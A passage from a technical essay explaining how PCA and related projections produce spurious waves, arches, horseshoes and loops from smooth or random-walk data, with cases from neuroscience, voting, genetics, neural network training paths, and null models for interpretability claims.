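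Smoothness alone is enough to produce waves in PCA. Suppose each signal is pure noise at 150 time points around a circle, smoothed by averaging over ten consecutive points. The correlations between time points then match the similarities in the ten-position example of the previous section, so PCA finds the same sine and cosine waves, although the signals have no event in common. The two slowest waves each explain only 7% of the variance, but a wave looks equally regular in a plot whether it explains 7% or 70%. Real samples would give rougher waves, since PCA mixes components whose variances are nearly equal.

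Photographs are smooth in space, and Dyer and Kording trace some of the oldest theoretical ideas about neural coding to the finding that PCA on images produces Fourier modes. Someone who found such waves in a network trained on images would need further evidence to attribute them to the network.

Shifts can produce waves even when the signal is jagged. In a worked example, Konstantin (2012) draws 50 random levels and holds each for five entries, which gives a jagged signal of 250 numbers. The dataset is 1,000 copies of this signal, each shifted by a random amount, with entries pushed off one end coming back at the other. PCA of these copies gives sines and cosines. Any part of the signal is equally likely to land at any position, so the covariance of two positions depends only on the distance between them, and the argument for the circle applies.

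Each wave's variance is proportional to the square of its strength in the original signal. PCA thus recovers how much of each frequency the signal contains but not how the waves line up, so a single bump and a signal with a quite different shape would have identical components if their waves had the same strengths. The slowest wave comes first for a broad bump, but any of several slow waves could come first for Konstantin's random levels.

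Small shifts can instead produce components that resemble derivatives of the leading one. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues derived this effect in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016). They analysed 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that compared two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart. Among the decision-related components, the second and third closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The experimenters had recorded the neurons in different sessions, and response timing varied from session to session.

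Suppose all the neurons respond to one signal z(t), and neuron i has strength a(i) and a small time shift τ(i). Its response is then approximately

a(i)·z(t + τ(i)) ≈ a(i)·z(t) + a(i)·τ(i)·z′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the signal. The responses are now mixtures of two time courses, z and z′, although the neurons encode only one signal. If the list of a(i) is at right angles to the list of a(i)·τ(i), PCA extracts the signal as one component and its slope as another. Including further terms of the expansion produces components that resemble higher derivatives.

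An exact solution exists for a large population with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) signal and Gaussian shifts unrelated to the neurons' strengths. The table gives each component's share of the sum of squares for uncentred data.

| Spread of the shifts, relative to the signal's width | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Equal | 73% | 20% | 5% |
| Double | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

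The second component here is exactly proportional to the derivative of the first. When the shifts are large, it accounts for a quarter of the sum of squares, so a rule that keeps every component above a set share of variance would keep it.

Plotting the slope of a bump against its height also produces a loop. The slope is positive while the signal rises, zero at the peak and negative while it falls, so the curve leaves the origin and returns by a different path. A single event with variable timing can therefore look like one turn of a cycle. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotating activity, can find rotations in data that have none.

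Shinn also shows that conventional cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations. The analyst computes components from one part of the data and measures how well they describe the rest, but the held-out signals are just as smooth, so the same waves describe them well. Plotting some of the original signals to see whether any of them oscillates is more informative. Changing the range also helps, because halving the range of a staircase halves the period of every component, while a real rhythm keeps its period.

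### Horseshoes in the votes of Congress

An arch can also appear when nobody knows the order of the items in advance. In *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied 669 votes in the 2005 US House of Representatives. They kept the 401 members who voted at least 90% of the time and measured the distance between two members as roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed.

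Diaconis and colleagues model voting by placing the members in a row from left to right and giving each bill a cut-point. Members to the left of the cut-point vote one way and those to the right vote the other way. Along the row, the vote switches on one bill after another and never switches back. This is the staircase again, with members in place of values and bills in place of dimensions, so PCA on the votes of a single row gives an arch. The real House has two parties, and its plot showed two horseshoes, one for each. Diaconis and colleagues report a similar picture from PCA applied directly to the votes.

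For their main analysis they replaced each distance d by 1 − exp(−d), because they considered disagreement most meaningful between members who vote alike. The formula barely changes short distances but reduces a distance of 1 to 0.63. They then used multidimensional scaling, a method for placing points so that their straight-line distances match a given table. It turns the table into centred inner products and takes the leading eigenvectors, the same operation as PCA on a similarity matrix.

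Three members, at positions 0, 0.5 and 1, are enough to show where the bend comes from. After the transformation, each neighbouring pair is 0.39 apart and the two ends are 0.63 apart. On a straight line the ends would be 0.79 apart, so the middle member must sit 0.23 off the line that joins them. Diaconis and colleagues point out that the method would return a straight row if it had exact distances over the whole range. The bend appears because the transformation shrinks long distances relative to short ones, and the model has no second political dimension.

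They prove the general case for members spaced evenly from x = 0 to x = 1. As the number of members grows, the first two components of the centred table approach

sin(3.67·(x − ½)) and cos(6.39·(x − ½)),

with angles in radians. The hidden order produces both waves. At either end of the row the angle in the sine has a size of 1.84 radians, or 105°, which is past the 90° where a sine peaks. The first component therefore reaches its extremes about 7% of the way in from each end and then turns back slightly. Two members can share a first score and have different second scores, so the second component is not exactly a quadratic function of the first, contrary to a common claim that the paper corrects. The parabola is exact for the staircase and only approximate here, and small departures from it near the ends are no evidence of a second variable. The same turn explains why the most extreme legislators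 in the real data were slightly inside the tips of the horseshoes.

To explain the two horseshoes, Diaconis and colleagues modelled the parties as two separate rows, with the largest possible distance between members of different parties. The first component then separates the parties, the second orders the members of one party and the third orders the members of the other. The model predicts eigenvalues of about 0.37, 0.069 and 0.069, while the values computed from the votes were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063. The second and third are nearly equal in both cases. But the first is 17 times the second in the votes and only 5 times in the model, so the model captures the pattern better than the proportions.

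The component that separates the parties also curves within each party. In the model, a member in the middle of a party's row scores about 25% higher on it than a member at either end. An observer could mistake this for stronger party loyalty in the middle of each party, which the model does not include.

For most members, the order along each curve agreed with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, an advocacy group that scores legislators on 20 selected votes. Two Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, had the same rating of 15% but were 248th and 373rd in the plot's order. Each had taken the liberal side three times out of 20, but never on the same vote. The order reflects who voted with whom, which overlaps with ideology but is not the same, so the outside ratings were needed to call it "left to right".

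Horseshoes appear in many other fields, and Diaconis and colleagues collect several cases. Position along the horseshoe closely followed altitude in a survey of ecological conditions across Belgium, and it followed distance to the water in counts of species around Boomer Lake. Ecologists see the shape so often that they have standard methods for removing it.

### Waves on maps of human genes

In 1978 Menozzi, Piazza and Cavalli-Sforza published maps that coloured each part of Europe by its score on a principal component of gene frequencies. The maps showed gradients, and later maps of other continents showed both gradients and waves. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues interpreted these patterns as traces of specific ancient migrations, such as the spread of the first farmers into Europe.

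Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, simulated genetic data without any such migration. In their simulation, 961 small populations on a 31-by-31 grid exchanged migrants with their neighbours at a constant rate everywhere, so the only structure was that nearby populations were genetically similar. They applied PCA to a 15-by-15 sample of the populations. The first two components were gradients across the region, at right angles to each other. The third was usually shaped like a saddle, and the fourth like a mound or a bowl. These patterns resemble those on the historical maps.

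The shapes are products of waves. If a and b are the angles for the two directions of the grid, the components are approximately cos(ka)·cos(mb) for whole numbers k and m. The slowest waves are cos a and cos b, which are the two gradients. Multiplying them gives the saddle, and adding cos 2a to cos 2b gives a bowl. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar result for physical systems on grids of any dimension, with eigenvalues that depend on the Fourier transform of the sampled states. The JPEG image format also uses products of cosines, which Novembre and Stephens explain are so close to the components of images that JPEG does not need to run PCA on each picture.

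On a square region the two gradients have equal variance, so any rotated pair of gradients fits equally well and chance decides the angle. The angle varied across the ten independent simulations, but four of them had a gradient between north-west and south-east. Anyone who had proposed a migration along that diagonal would have found support in all four. Two independently trained networks can also agree on the direction of a gradient by chance, so their agreement is weak evidence.

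Significance tests don't rule out these artifacts either. In another simulation, Novembre and Stephens placed 100 populations along a line and sampled 50 individuals at 1,000 genetic markers. A standard test found 12 significant components out of a possible 49. All the structure came from position along the line, so counting significant components would have overstated the number of underlying variables twelvefold. For studies that use components to correct for ancestry, their paper suggests trying squares and other nonlinear functions of the early components, as well as or instead of the later ones.

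An arch can still reveal real structure, as it does for the greenish warbler, a songbird. Its populations form a ring around the Tibetan plateau, but the birds do not interbreed where the two ends meet in Siberia. Novembre and Stephens applied PCA to 62 markers from these birds and found a horseshoe. The first component followed position along the ring, and the second followed distance from its midpoint. If neighbours had interbred all the way around, genetic similarity would have continued around the ring and the plot would have closed into a circle. The gap in the horseshoe therefore reflects a real break between the two ends, even though the bend is generic.

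The simulations show that the maps would look much the same without the ancient migrations, so the maps alone are not evidence for them. Reich, Price and Patterson (2008), in *Principal component analysis of genetic data*, cautiously write that the gradients may have other interpretations. The simulations do not rule out the migrations, which archaeology or ancient DNA could still support.

Later simulations by François and colleagues included an expansion of farmers across Europe, with various amounts of interbreeding with the hunter-gatherers already there. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* reports that the gradients often ran at right angles to the expansion, and attributes this to allele surfing, in which gene variants that happen to be at the front of an expansion spread with it and become common. So even someone who was right that a migration had happened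 could have misread its direction from the map.

One response is to build the expected local similarity into the analysis. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) combined PCA with kriging, which predicts values at one place from values nearby. They aimed to recover broad population structure while correcting for the periodic patterns that local similarity creates.

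### What each shape supports

When similarity falls with distance in two dimensions, a plot of the first two components can look like a map of the region. The map is somewhat distorted because the components are shaped like cosines, which crowd points near its edges. If the region is more than about twice as long as it is wide, a full wave along its length varies more slowly than half a wave across its width. The second component then varies along the length, as the first does, and the plot shows an arch instead of a map. A plot of a language model's vectors for cities could show either a map or an arch, depending on which cities the analyst chose.

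| Shape | What is enough to produce it | What one may still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Arch, component 2 against 1 | Ordered items whose similarity levels off with distance | The items have an order, and the path through their vectors bends. The second axis need not measure anything. |
| Twisted spiral, components 1 to 3 | The same ordered items, with a third component close to a cubic function of the first | The path bends in at least three dimensions. The twist is no evidence of a cycle. |
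| Closed loop, component 2 against 1 | Items around a circle, or one signal that rises and falls with small shifts in timing | The first and last items have similar vectors. Whether the quantity itself repeats needs separate evidence. |
| Wave, one component against position or value | Smooth signals, or shifted copies of one signal | Similarity depends mostly on distance. A real period keeps its length when the range changes. |
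| Grid-like map, component 2 against 1 | Similarity that falls with distance in two dimensions | Items close together in the layout have similar vectors. The directions of the axes can be arbitrary. |

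## Paths through training or through layers

Successive states of a neural network are similar because each one is the previous state plus a change. During training, an optimiser adds a small update to the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) at every step. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Researchers often apply PCA to such a sequence of states and plot the path. The plot usually shows a smooth arch, but a path with no preferred direction would also produce one.

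### A random walk in many dimensions

In a random walk, each step ignores all the steps before it:

x(t) = x(t − 1) + ξ(t),

where the steps ξ(t) are independent and average to zero. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what PCA does to such a walk when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of typical size 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. The steps are therefore almost at right angles to one another, and a walk with steps of equal length is a slightly noisy version of the staircase.

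The staircase's waves and variances follow from a short calculation. Let G be the centred similarity matrix of n points on a staircase, and let L be the operation that takes second differences of a list u:

(Lu)(t) = 2u(t) − u(t − 1) − u(t + 1).

At each end, where a neighbour is missing, the end value stands in for it. Positions are sums of steps, and G holds products of two positions, so G amounts to summing twice. Taking differences twice undoes this, and L(Gu) = u for any list u that sums to zero. Now let u(t) = cos(πk(t − ½)/n), with angles in radians. Since cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b,

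Lu = 2(1 − cos(πk/n)) · u.

The wave is an eigenvector of L and therefore also of G, with eigenvalue

λ(k) = 1 / (2(1 − cos(πk/n))).

For n = 4 this gives 1.71, 0.50 and 0.29, the sums of squares in the first section's table.

In a long walk the half-step offset hardly matters, so component k follows cos(πkt/n). Its eigenvalue is close to n²/(π²k²). The sum of 1/k² over all whole numbers is π²/6, so the eigenvalues add up to n²/6, and component k explains a share of

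6 / (π²k²).

These shares are the same as the staircase's, at 61%, 15% and 7%. The first two components therefore hold 76% of the variance of pure noise, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round to about 80%. The first twelve hold 95%, and about the first 61 hold 99%.

A random walk of 1,000 steps of length 1 typically ends about 32 units from its start. Its first principal component covers 28 of those units, so the plot misleadingly looks like steady progress in one direction, even though an average step advances only 0.03 units that way. The progress looks large because PCA is fitted to the completed walk and finds the direction along which its positions vary most.

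One reviewer of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's paper objected to its loose approximations, such as circulant matrices, and trusted the conclusions only qualitatively. But the formula matched the paper's simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and economists have since proved the same waves and shares under weaker conditions.

Economists became interested in this effect after Harald Uhlig compared 245 economic time series with artificial series that were independent of each other but changed equally slowly. The leading components explained such similar shares of the variation in both sets that he at first suspected a coding error. Onatski and Wang (2024) show in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* that the leading waves appear as the numbers of dimensions and steps grow at any relative rate, so there need not be more dimensions than steps. Each dimension is a separate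 random walk, and averaging over enough of them brings out the common wave pattern. About 50 dimensions were enough in their simulations. The noise must also spread over many directions, so a network with a billion weights would not meet the condition if nearly all its random movement lay in three directions.

### Momentum, drift and a pull towards a centre

The steps of real optimisers depend on earlier steps. With momentum, each step keeps a fraction γ of the previous one. The waves stay the same, and so do the shares in a very long walk. In a walk of 1,000 steps, the first component's share of the variance rises from 61% to 62.5% when γ is 0.9, and to 76% when γ is 0.99, according to Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula.

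Drift is a constant push added to every step. Its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random movement grows only with the square root, so even a small drift matters in a long run. Over 1,000 steps, a drift of 4.5% of a step's length contributes as much variance as all the random movement. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein write that the first component then captures the drift and the others behave like a walk without it. This needs a correction, because the first component of a driftless walk is half a wave, which is nearly the same as a steady rise. The second component therefore stays close to a full wave, and plotting it against the first still gives an arch.

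The baseline also depends on choices that analysts rarely mention. The table gives the shares for long walks in many dimensions, and the point in the run where component 2 turns back.

| Path | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | First turn of component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% | 50% |
| The same, with drift contributing half the variance | 80% | 8% | 4% | 50% |
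| Plain walk, measured from its start without centring | 81% | 9% | 3% | 33% |
| Steps twice as long in the first half of the run | 66% | 13% | 6% | 36% |

A pull towards a centre has the opposite effect on the shares. Suppose that at each step the walk also loses a fraction α of its distance from a central point, as weights might when they are close to a minimum of the loss (the error that training reduces). If the walk starts at the centre, the pull has almost no effect at first. After roughly 1/(2α) steps, the pull balances the noise, and the walk wanders at a nearly constant distance from the centre without returning to it. Its slow waves then have more equal variances. In one of Onatski and Wang's examples, with pulls of various strengths, the first component's share fell to 38%.

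If the pull is weak in some directions and strong in others, the directions with weak pull dominate the plot. In a training path, the loss changes least in those directions, so the components with the most variance may matter least to performance.

### Plots of training, then and now

Before 2018, several researchers had found that the first few principal components captured 80–90% of the variance of training paths. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recount on a poster that this suggested training is noisy but moves consistently in a few dimensions. They tested the idea on a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. They recorded the weights at every step during the first, middle and last 1,500 steps of training.

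ResNet-50's plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component was larger. At first, the linear classifier moved more directly than a random walk, and later it resembled a random walk with a pull. In the published version, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein add a small network trained on handwritten digits and describe all three models as resembling a random walk with drift.

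Training can make progress despite this resemblance. ResNet-50, for example, reached 71% accuracy on a task with a thousand categories. A staircase path only needs each step to go in a new direction, and every one of those steps could be useful. The arch is generic geometry in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish learning from noise.

Comparison with random walks still matters for recent work. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) studied small transformers that memorise arithmetic examples and only much later learn to solve new ones. One component explained 68–83% of the variance in the paths of their attention weights, and Xu calls this movement essentially one-dimensional. The share was 5–20 standard deviations higher than for random walks.

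That comparison rules out a plain random walk, but the excess over the random-walk baseline of 61% is modest. The first component's share of the variance is nearly the same for all random walks in thousands of dimensions, so even a small excess is many standard deviations. Xu saved the weights every 100 steps, and the addition models generalised after about 2,900, so the path has only about 30 points. With so few points, a steady drift about a quarter as large as the random part of each change would bring the first component's share to 80%. Xu's own intervention also counts against the one-dimensional reading. Suppressing the part of the gradient outside the leading subspace prevented the networks from generalising, so they needed movement outside it.

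*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) also describes a path as overwhelmingly one-dimensional, using PCA without centring. Its stated reason is that centring would remove the steady drift, but the drift would remain after subtracting the mean position, because the points would still run from one side of the mean to the other. Without centring, the first component of a random walk holds 81% of the sum of squares, so the path's share must exceed that to show that it is more one-dimensional than a random walk.

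A path that looks low-dimensional can be no lower-dimensional than a random walk. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) searched for a single input vector that makes a language model reproduce a given text, and lengthened the text one token at a time. The successive vectors form a path. For one text of 1,000 tokens, two principal components explained 65.7% of the variance, less than the 76% expected of a random walk. Explaining 99% took 83 components on average for Llama-3.1-8B and between 31 and 50 for three smaller models, compared with about 61 for a random walk with equal steps. The lower counts may not show that the text matters, because a random walk with a few long steps among many short ones also needs fewer components.

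Tarasov and colleagues found that equally good vectors, reached from the same starting point with different learning rates, were far apart and nearly at right angles. They conclude that the low dimensionality is a property of the optimiser's path, while the set of solutions is wide.

Other mapping methods have similar problems. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) shows spiral paths for language models in t-SNE, a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighbours together. It interprets the spirals mainly as visualisation artifacts.

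Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, recommend always comparing PCA on the positions with PCA on the changes, which takes little extra computation. The changes in a random walk are independent, so no component stands out if the noise is equally strong in all directions. If a direction dominates the positions but does not stand out among the changes, its share of the variance probably comes from accumulated noise. A weak, steady drift can produce the same pattern, so the check is better at finding shared directions than at ruling out drift.

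### Samplers and layers

Samplers also produce arches. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, for example, explores the weights around a trained network by taking gradient steps with added noise. A researcher who plots its path may see it travel smoothly from one side to the other and suspect a hidden bias, even though every other measurement is stable. Restarting the sampler from the same point with new noise tests this. The displacements from start to finish point the same way each time if there is a bias, and their inner products average about zero if there isn't. A shared leading axis isn't enough to establish a bias, because a direction with a weak pull would give the runs the same axis without a consistent sign.

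A path through layers has few points in many dimensions, so it easily meets the conditions for an arch. Even if each layer wrote something unrelated in a new direction, component 1 would rise with depth, and component 2 would peak in the middle layers and then fall. An analyst might read these curves as one thing that builds up with depth and another that is strongest in the middle layers.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) follows the last token of many prompts through several models. The projected points form smooth curves ordered by layer, which the paper presents as the first discovery of a "layer-aligned geometric trajectory". But each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, so one would expect smooth, ordered curves whatever the layers compute. The curves could still be useful for comparing models if they differ from one another more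 than paths with random updates do.

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found curving paths with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress vectors to two dimensions and reconstruct them. The paths straightened in later layers, where successive points were also further apart. Uneven spacing alone changes the shape of a path. If steps in the later half of a walk are twice as long as in the earlier half, component 2 turns 64% of the way through, which mirrors the table's last row.

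*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) avoids the projection by measuring curvature in the full space. Its null model replaces the direction of each layer's update with a random one but keeps its length, and repeats this 1,000 times. One statistic is the number of turns between successive updates that are sharper than 100° or gentler than 80°. Another is the length of the path divided by the distance between its ends, which would be about 4.9 for 24 equal random steps. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all random turns are within a few degrees of 90°, so any consistent relation between successive layers will stand out. Passing this test therefore shows that the updates are related, but not what relates them.

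### When a turning point means something

In a plot of component 2 against component 1, a plain random walk turns at its middle step, and in many dimensions it does so almost exactly, every time. The turning point is where analysts are most likely to see an event, such as a network abandoning one strategy for another, but a turn halfway through training is not evidence of one, even if ten training runs all show it.

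A turn elsewhere is more interesting, but it still has ordinary explanations. The table shows that longer early steps move it to 36% of the run and that leaving out centring moves it to 33%. Learning rates often fall during training, and every run with the same schedule would turn early for that reason. Unevenly spaced checkpoints (saved copies of the network) have a similar effect. A usable test has to deal with these first:

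1. Measure the distances between successive saved states, and build a staircase whose steps have those lengths and are all at right angles. Apply PCA with the same centring, and note where its second component turns.
2. See whether the real path turns somewhere else, and whether it does so again with other random seeds.
3. Repeat the analysis on a shortened run. For a plain random walk of 1,000 steps, keeping only the first 600 moves the turn from step 500 to step 300, while a real event should stay at its step.
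4. Compare the turn with a measure that does not come from the plotted vectors.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, describe a case in which the turn reflects a real change in how the network solves its task. They trained small transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from up to 16 examples. The rules came from a fixed set, whose size varied from model to model. A network can solve this task by memorising the set or by using ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. With sets of intermediate size, the networks first approached the general method and then switched to memorising.

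Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's predictions on 512 fixed sequences throughout training and ran PCA on the predictions from all the networks together. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance, which is stronger evidence of common structure than 76% for a single path. Independent random walks of equal size would each move in different directions, so two components would explain only about 7% of the variance across 24 of them.

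In the plot, the paths of the intermediate models bend towards the point for ridge regression and then turn away. Carroll and colleagues warn that such turns can be Lissajous effects, and they interpret the turns in their plot as meaningful only because these agree with the loss on new rules. That loss is lowest when a network is closest to the general method. In runs of 150,000 steps, the loss reached its minimum at step 9,200 for 64 rules and step 14,700 for 128 rules, and the turns of component 2 coincided with these minima.

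The most convincing evidence is that the turn comes later when there are more rules to memorise. All the models had the same starting weights, learning-rate schedule and checkpoints, so none of these can explain the difference. The loss is also a reasonably independent measure, since it comes from different sequences than the plot, although both depend on the same network's predictions. Carroll and colleagues combined evenly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints, but found fairly different curves when they used only the evenly spaced ones.

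Even a generic arch can carry some information about timing. Carroll and colleagues interpret the first component as "development time", which advances quickly when the network changes quickly and stalls when the network does. If a network changes mostly in two bursts, the second component may turn between them, far from the middle of the run, and so help to locate the stages. The staircase with matched step lengths would turn there too, because it has the same bursts, so a separate measure, such as the loss on new rules, is needed to show what changed in the network as well as when.

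## Choosing a comparison that keeps the smoothness

The staircase with matched step lengths is a null model for a path, and claims about other shapes need null models too. Schreiber and Schmitz, quoted in *Review of Nonlinear Methods and Modelling*, describe the aim as finding "the least interesting explanation that cannot be ruled out". Analysts often make their comparison data by shuffling, but shuffling destroys smoothness, so a smooth quantity will easily stand out from the shuffled data even if it has no other structure.

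### Why smooth quantities pass a shuffle test

When two unrelated signals at 150 points around a circle are each made by averaging noise over ten consecutive points, both change slowly. Their highs and lows often overlap by chance, so their correlation has a typical size of 0.21. Shuffling one signal scatters its highs and lows, and the typical size falls to 0.08. An analyst who tests at the 5% level against shuffled copies will therefore call about 45% of unrelated pairs related. With 1,500 points and the same smoothness around the circle, the figure rises to about 80%, because denser sampling shrinks the correlations only for shuffled signals.

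Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, had this problem with physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by reducing how much their output violates it. They trained 36 networks on 12 equations and re-expressed the hidden layers with sparse autoencoders. They correlated the autoencoders' features with physical quantities, such as the steepness of the true solution, at 4,000 held-out points in space and time. Every quantity passed a permutation test with a Z-score above 5, meaning the real correlation was more than five standard deviations above the shuffled ones. With 4,000 points, a shuffled quantity's correlation with any one feature is typically about 0.016, so a real correlation of 0.08 is enough to pass.

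### Other networks as the comparison

Patil and colleagues replaced the shuffle with null networks. For each of the six equations on which they developed the method, they used five untrained networks of the same design and 15 networks trained on the other equations. They ran the same analysis on every network, with a separate autoencoder for each. A quantity passes if its score in the network trained on that equation exceeds the 95th percentile of its scores in the null networks.

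Of the 25 quantities, 13 passed when scored by correlation with the best single feature, and 16 passed when scored by a linear probe on the whole layer. The clearest pass was the shock wave in the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, where a probe predicted 85% of the variation in the solution's steepness, against a threshold of 42.5%. In the heat equation, whose solution is a smooth spreading bump, probes predicted nearly all the variation in every network, trained or not. The heat network had learned its solution to within 0.1%, so a quantity that fails this test may still be present in the network, but its presence is not evidence of what training did.

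With 20 null networks, the 95th percentile is close to the second-highest score. Each of the other equations contributes three networks, so a single equation with a similar solution can set the threshold. The result therefore depends on which equations are in the set.

Passing the test can also mislead. One network failed to solve an equation for a wave moving at speed 30, with an error of 98%. Yet one of its features had a correlation of 0.96 with the wave's moving coordinate, x − 30t, which exceeded the null. Since x runs only from −1 to 1 while 30t runs from 0 to 30, the coordinate depends mostly on time. Once Patil and colleagues removed the effect of time, the correlation fell to −0.04.

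Patil and colleagues also fixed five predictions in advance and tested them on three new equations, and all five held. For one form of the Burgers equation, a probe predicted 99% of the variation in the diffusion term, against a threshold of 15%. As predicted, a probe for the size of the solution, which any network represents, did not beat the null by the required margin. A simple formula using position, time and the network's output predicted 81–96% of the variation in the advection terms, which describe transport, but only 36–70% in the diffusion terms. The diffusion terms are therefore better evidence that the hidden layer holds more information than the network's output.

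Untrained networks are a useful comparison here because their inputs (positions and times) are already smooth. But if a language model has a separate token for each number, an untrained copy assigns unrelated random vectors to 17 and 18. Its number representations aren't smooth, so it is as weak a comparison as a shuffle. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, recommends testing explanations against networks with randomised weights. It argues that no such artifact can remain if the weights are fully reset. This is true of patterns that random computation would produce, but not of an arch that appears because a trained network represents numbers smoothly.

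### Random curves with the same distances

For an ordered quantity in a language model, a better comparison is a set of random curves that are as smooth as the real one. To build them, the analyst starts with the full vectors, one for each of n evenly spaced values, and uses the squared distances between them. Unlike inner products, these distances do not change when the analyst centres the vectors.

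1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of vectors. Average it over all pairs that are d steps apart, and call the result D(d).
2. Fill an n-by-n table with D(|i − j|). From each entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. The result, K, is a table of centred inner products.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K. Averaging can leave some negative eigenvalues, which no set of points can have. Set these to zero and rescale the others to keep the total.
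4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, and place the results side by side as the columns of a table B.
5. Draw a table Z of independent standard normal numbers, with one row for each column of B and m columns, where m is the number of entries in a real vector. The rows of BZ/√m are the points of one random curve.
6. Run the whole analysis on this curve, including any search over components or viewing angles that came before the claim. Record the number on which the claim rests.
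7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 many times, for instance 999. If b of N random curves score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value, which keeps the false positive rate at or below the stated level. With this formula, a small null set limits how low the p-value can go. With 20 null networks, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048.

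On the four-step staircase, D(1), D(2) and D(3) are 1, 2 and 3, and step 2 of the recipe gives exactly the similarity matrix in the first section. Squared distances in a random walk also grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the random curves for a staircase are random walks, and the staircase's arch would not pass the test.

The random curves have no features tied to particular values, such as a kink at 1914. Averaging over all pairs spreads the effect of such a kink thinly over D(d), so a curve of years with the kink would bend more sharply there than the random curves do. But the random curves keep everything that depends only on the distance between values, including a real period. If values ten apart are similar, D(d) dips at 10, 20 and 30, and the random curves also repeat. To test for a period, the analyst should first replace D(d) with a fitted curve that only rises, such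 as c(1 − e^(−d/σ)).

The p-value can be misleading when the vectors are long. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the random curves have nearly the same shape and even a tiny departure from them is highly statistically significant. Reporting the size of the difference is therefore important too. Entries of real vectors also tend to rise and fall together, so the vectors behave as if they had far fewer entries.

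*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes the tensor maximum entropy method, which can take account of smoothness. The method generates artificial data that match the recordings' means and chosen covariances on average but otherwise have as little structure as possible. The analyst can match the covariances across time only, across time and neurons, or across time, neurons and stimuli. To apply the method to a network, the analyst treats the values of the represented quantity as time points and the entries of the vectors as neurons.

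*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used the method to test whether activity in the motor cortex rotates. The rotation was significant for the full set of neurons, but not when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle or movement signals. A non-significant result can therefore reflect a small number of signals rather than a lack of structure.

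### What each null rules out

| Null model | What it keeps | What one can rule out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled values | The vectors, but not their order | No relation to the quantity at all |
| Random curves with the same distances | The average distance between values d steps apart | A shape that follows from smoothness |
| Phase-randomised copies | The strength of every wave | A shape that follows from the strengths of the waves alone |
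| Random walk | The length of each step | Accumulated noise |
| Untrained networks | The architecture and the inputs | A shape that the architecture makes from its inputs |
| Networks trained on other tasks | The architecture and the general effects of training | A shape that training on any similar task would produce |
| Random subspaces of the same rank | The activations and the number of dimensions | A result that any few directions would give |

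Ideally, a null model removes the claimed structure and little else. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a different null for each of its measures. It shuffles the labels to test whether a classifier can read a label from the vectors. It reorders the vectors' entries separately for each condition to test whether the same direction encodes the label under different conditions. This preserves the statistics within each condition and breaks only the shared direction.

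*A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) describes the standard steps of phase randomisation: taking a signal's Fourier transform, changing each wave's phase by a random angle, and transforming back. The copy has the same correlation at every distance as the original, but the waves line up differently, so a single sharp bump becomes an irregular ripple around the whole circle.

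In a set of vectors, each entry forms its own signal. *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables* shows how to preserve the correlations between signals as well, by changing each wave's phase by the same angle in every signal. PCA then finds exactly the same principal directions and variances in the copies as in the original. The copies therefore can't test claims about explained variance or the number of dimensions, but they can test whether something happens at a particular value.

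Phase randomisation also treats the last value as a neighbour of the first, which creates a false jump when the two differ. An example in *Surrogate time series* avoids this by using a stretch of data whose ends match. For years or line positions, the random curves from the recipe are a better choice because they do not require the two ends to meet.

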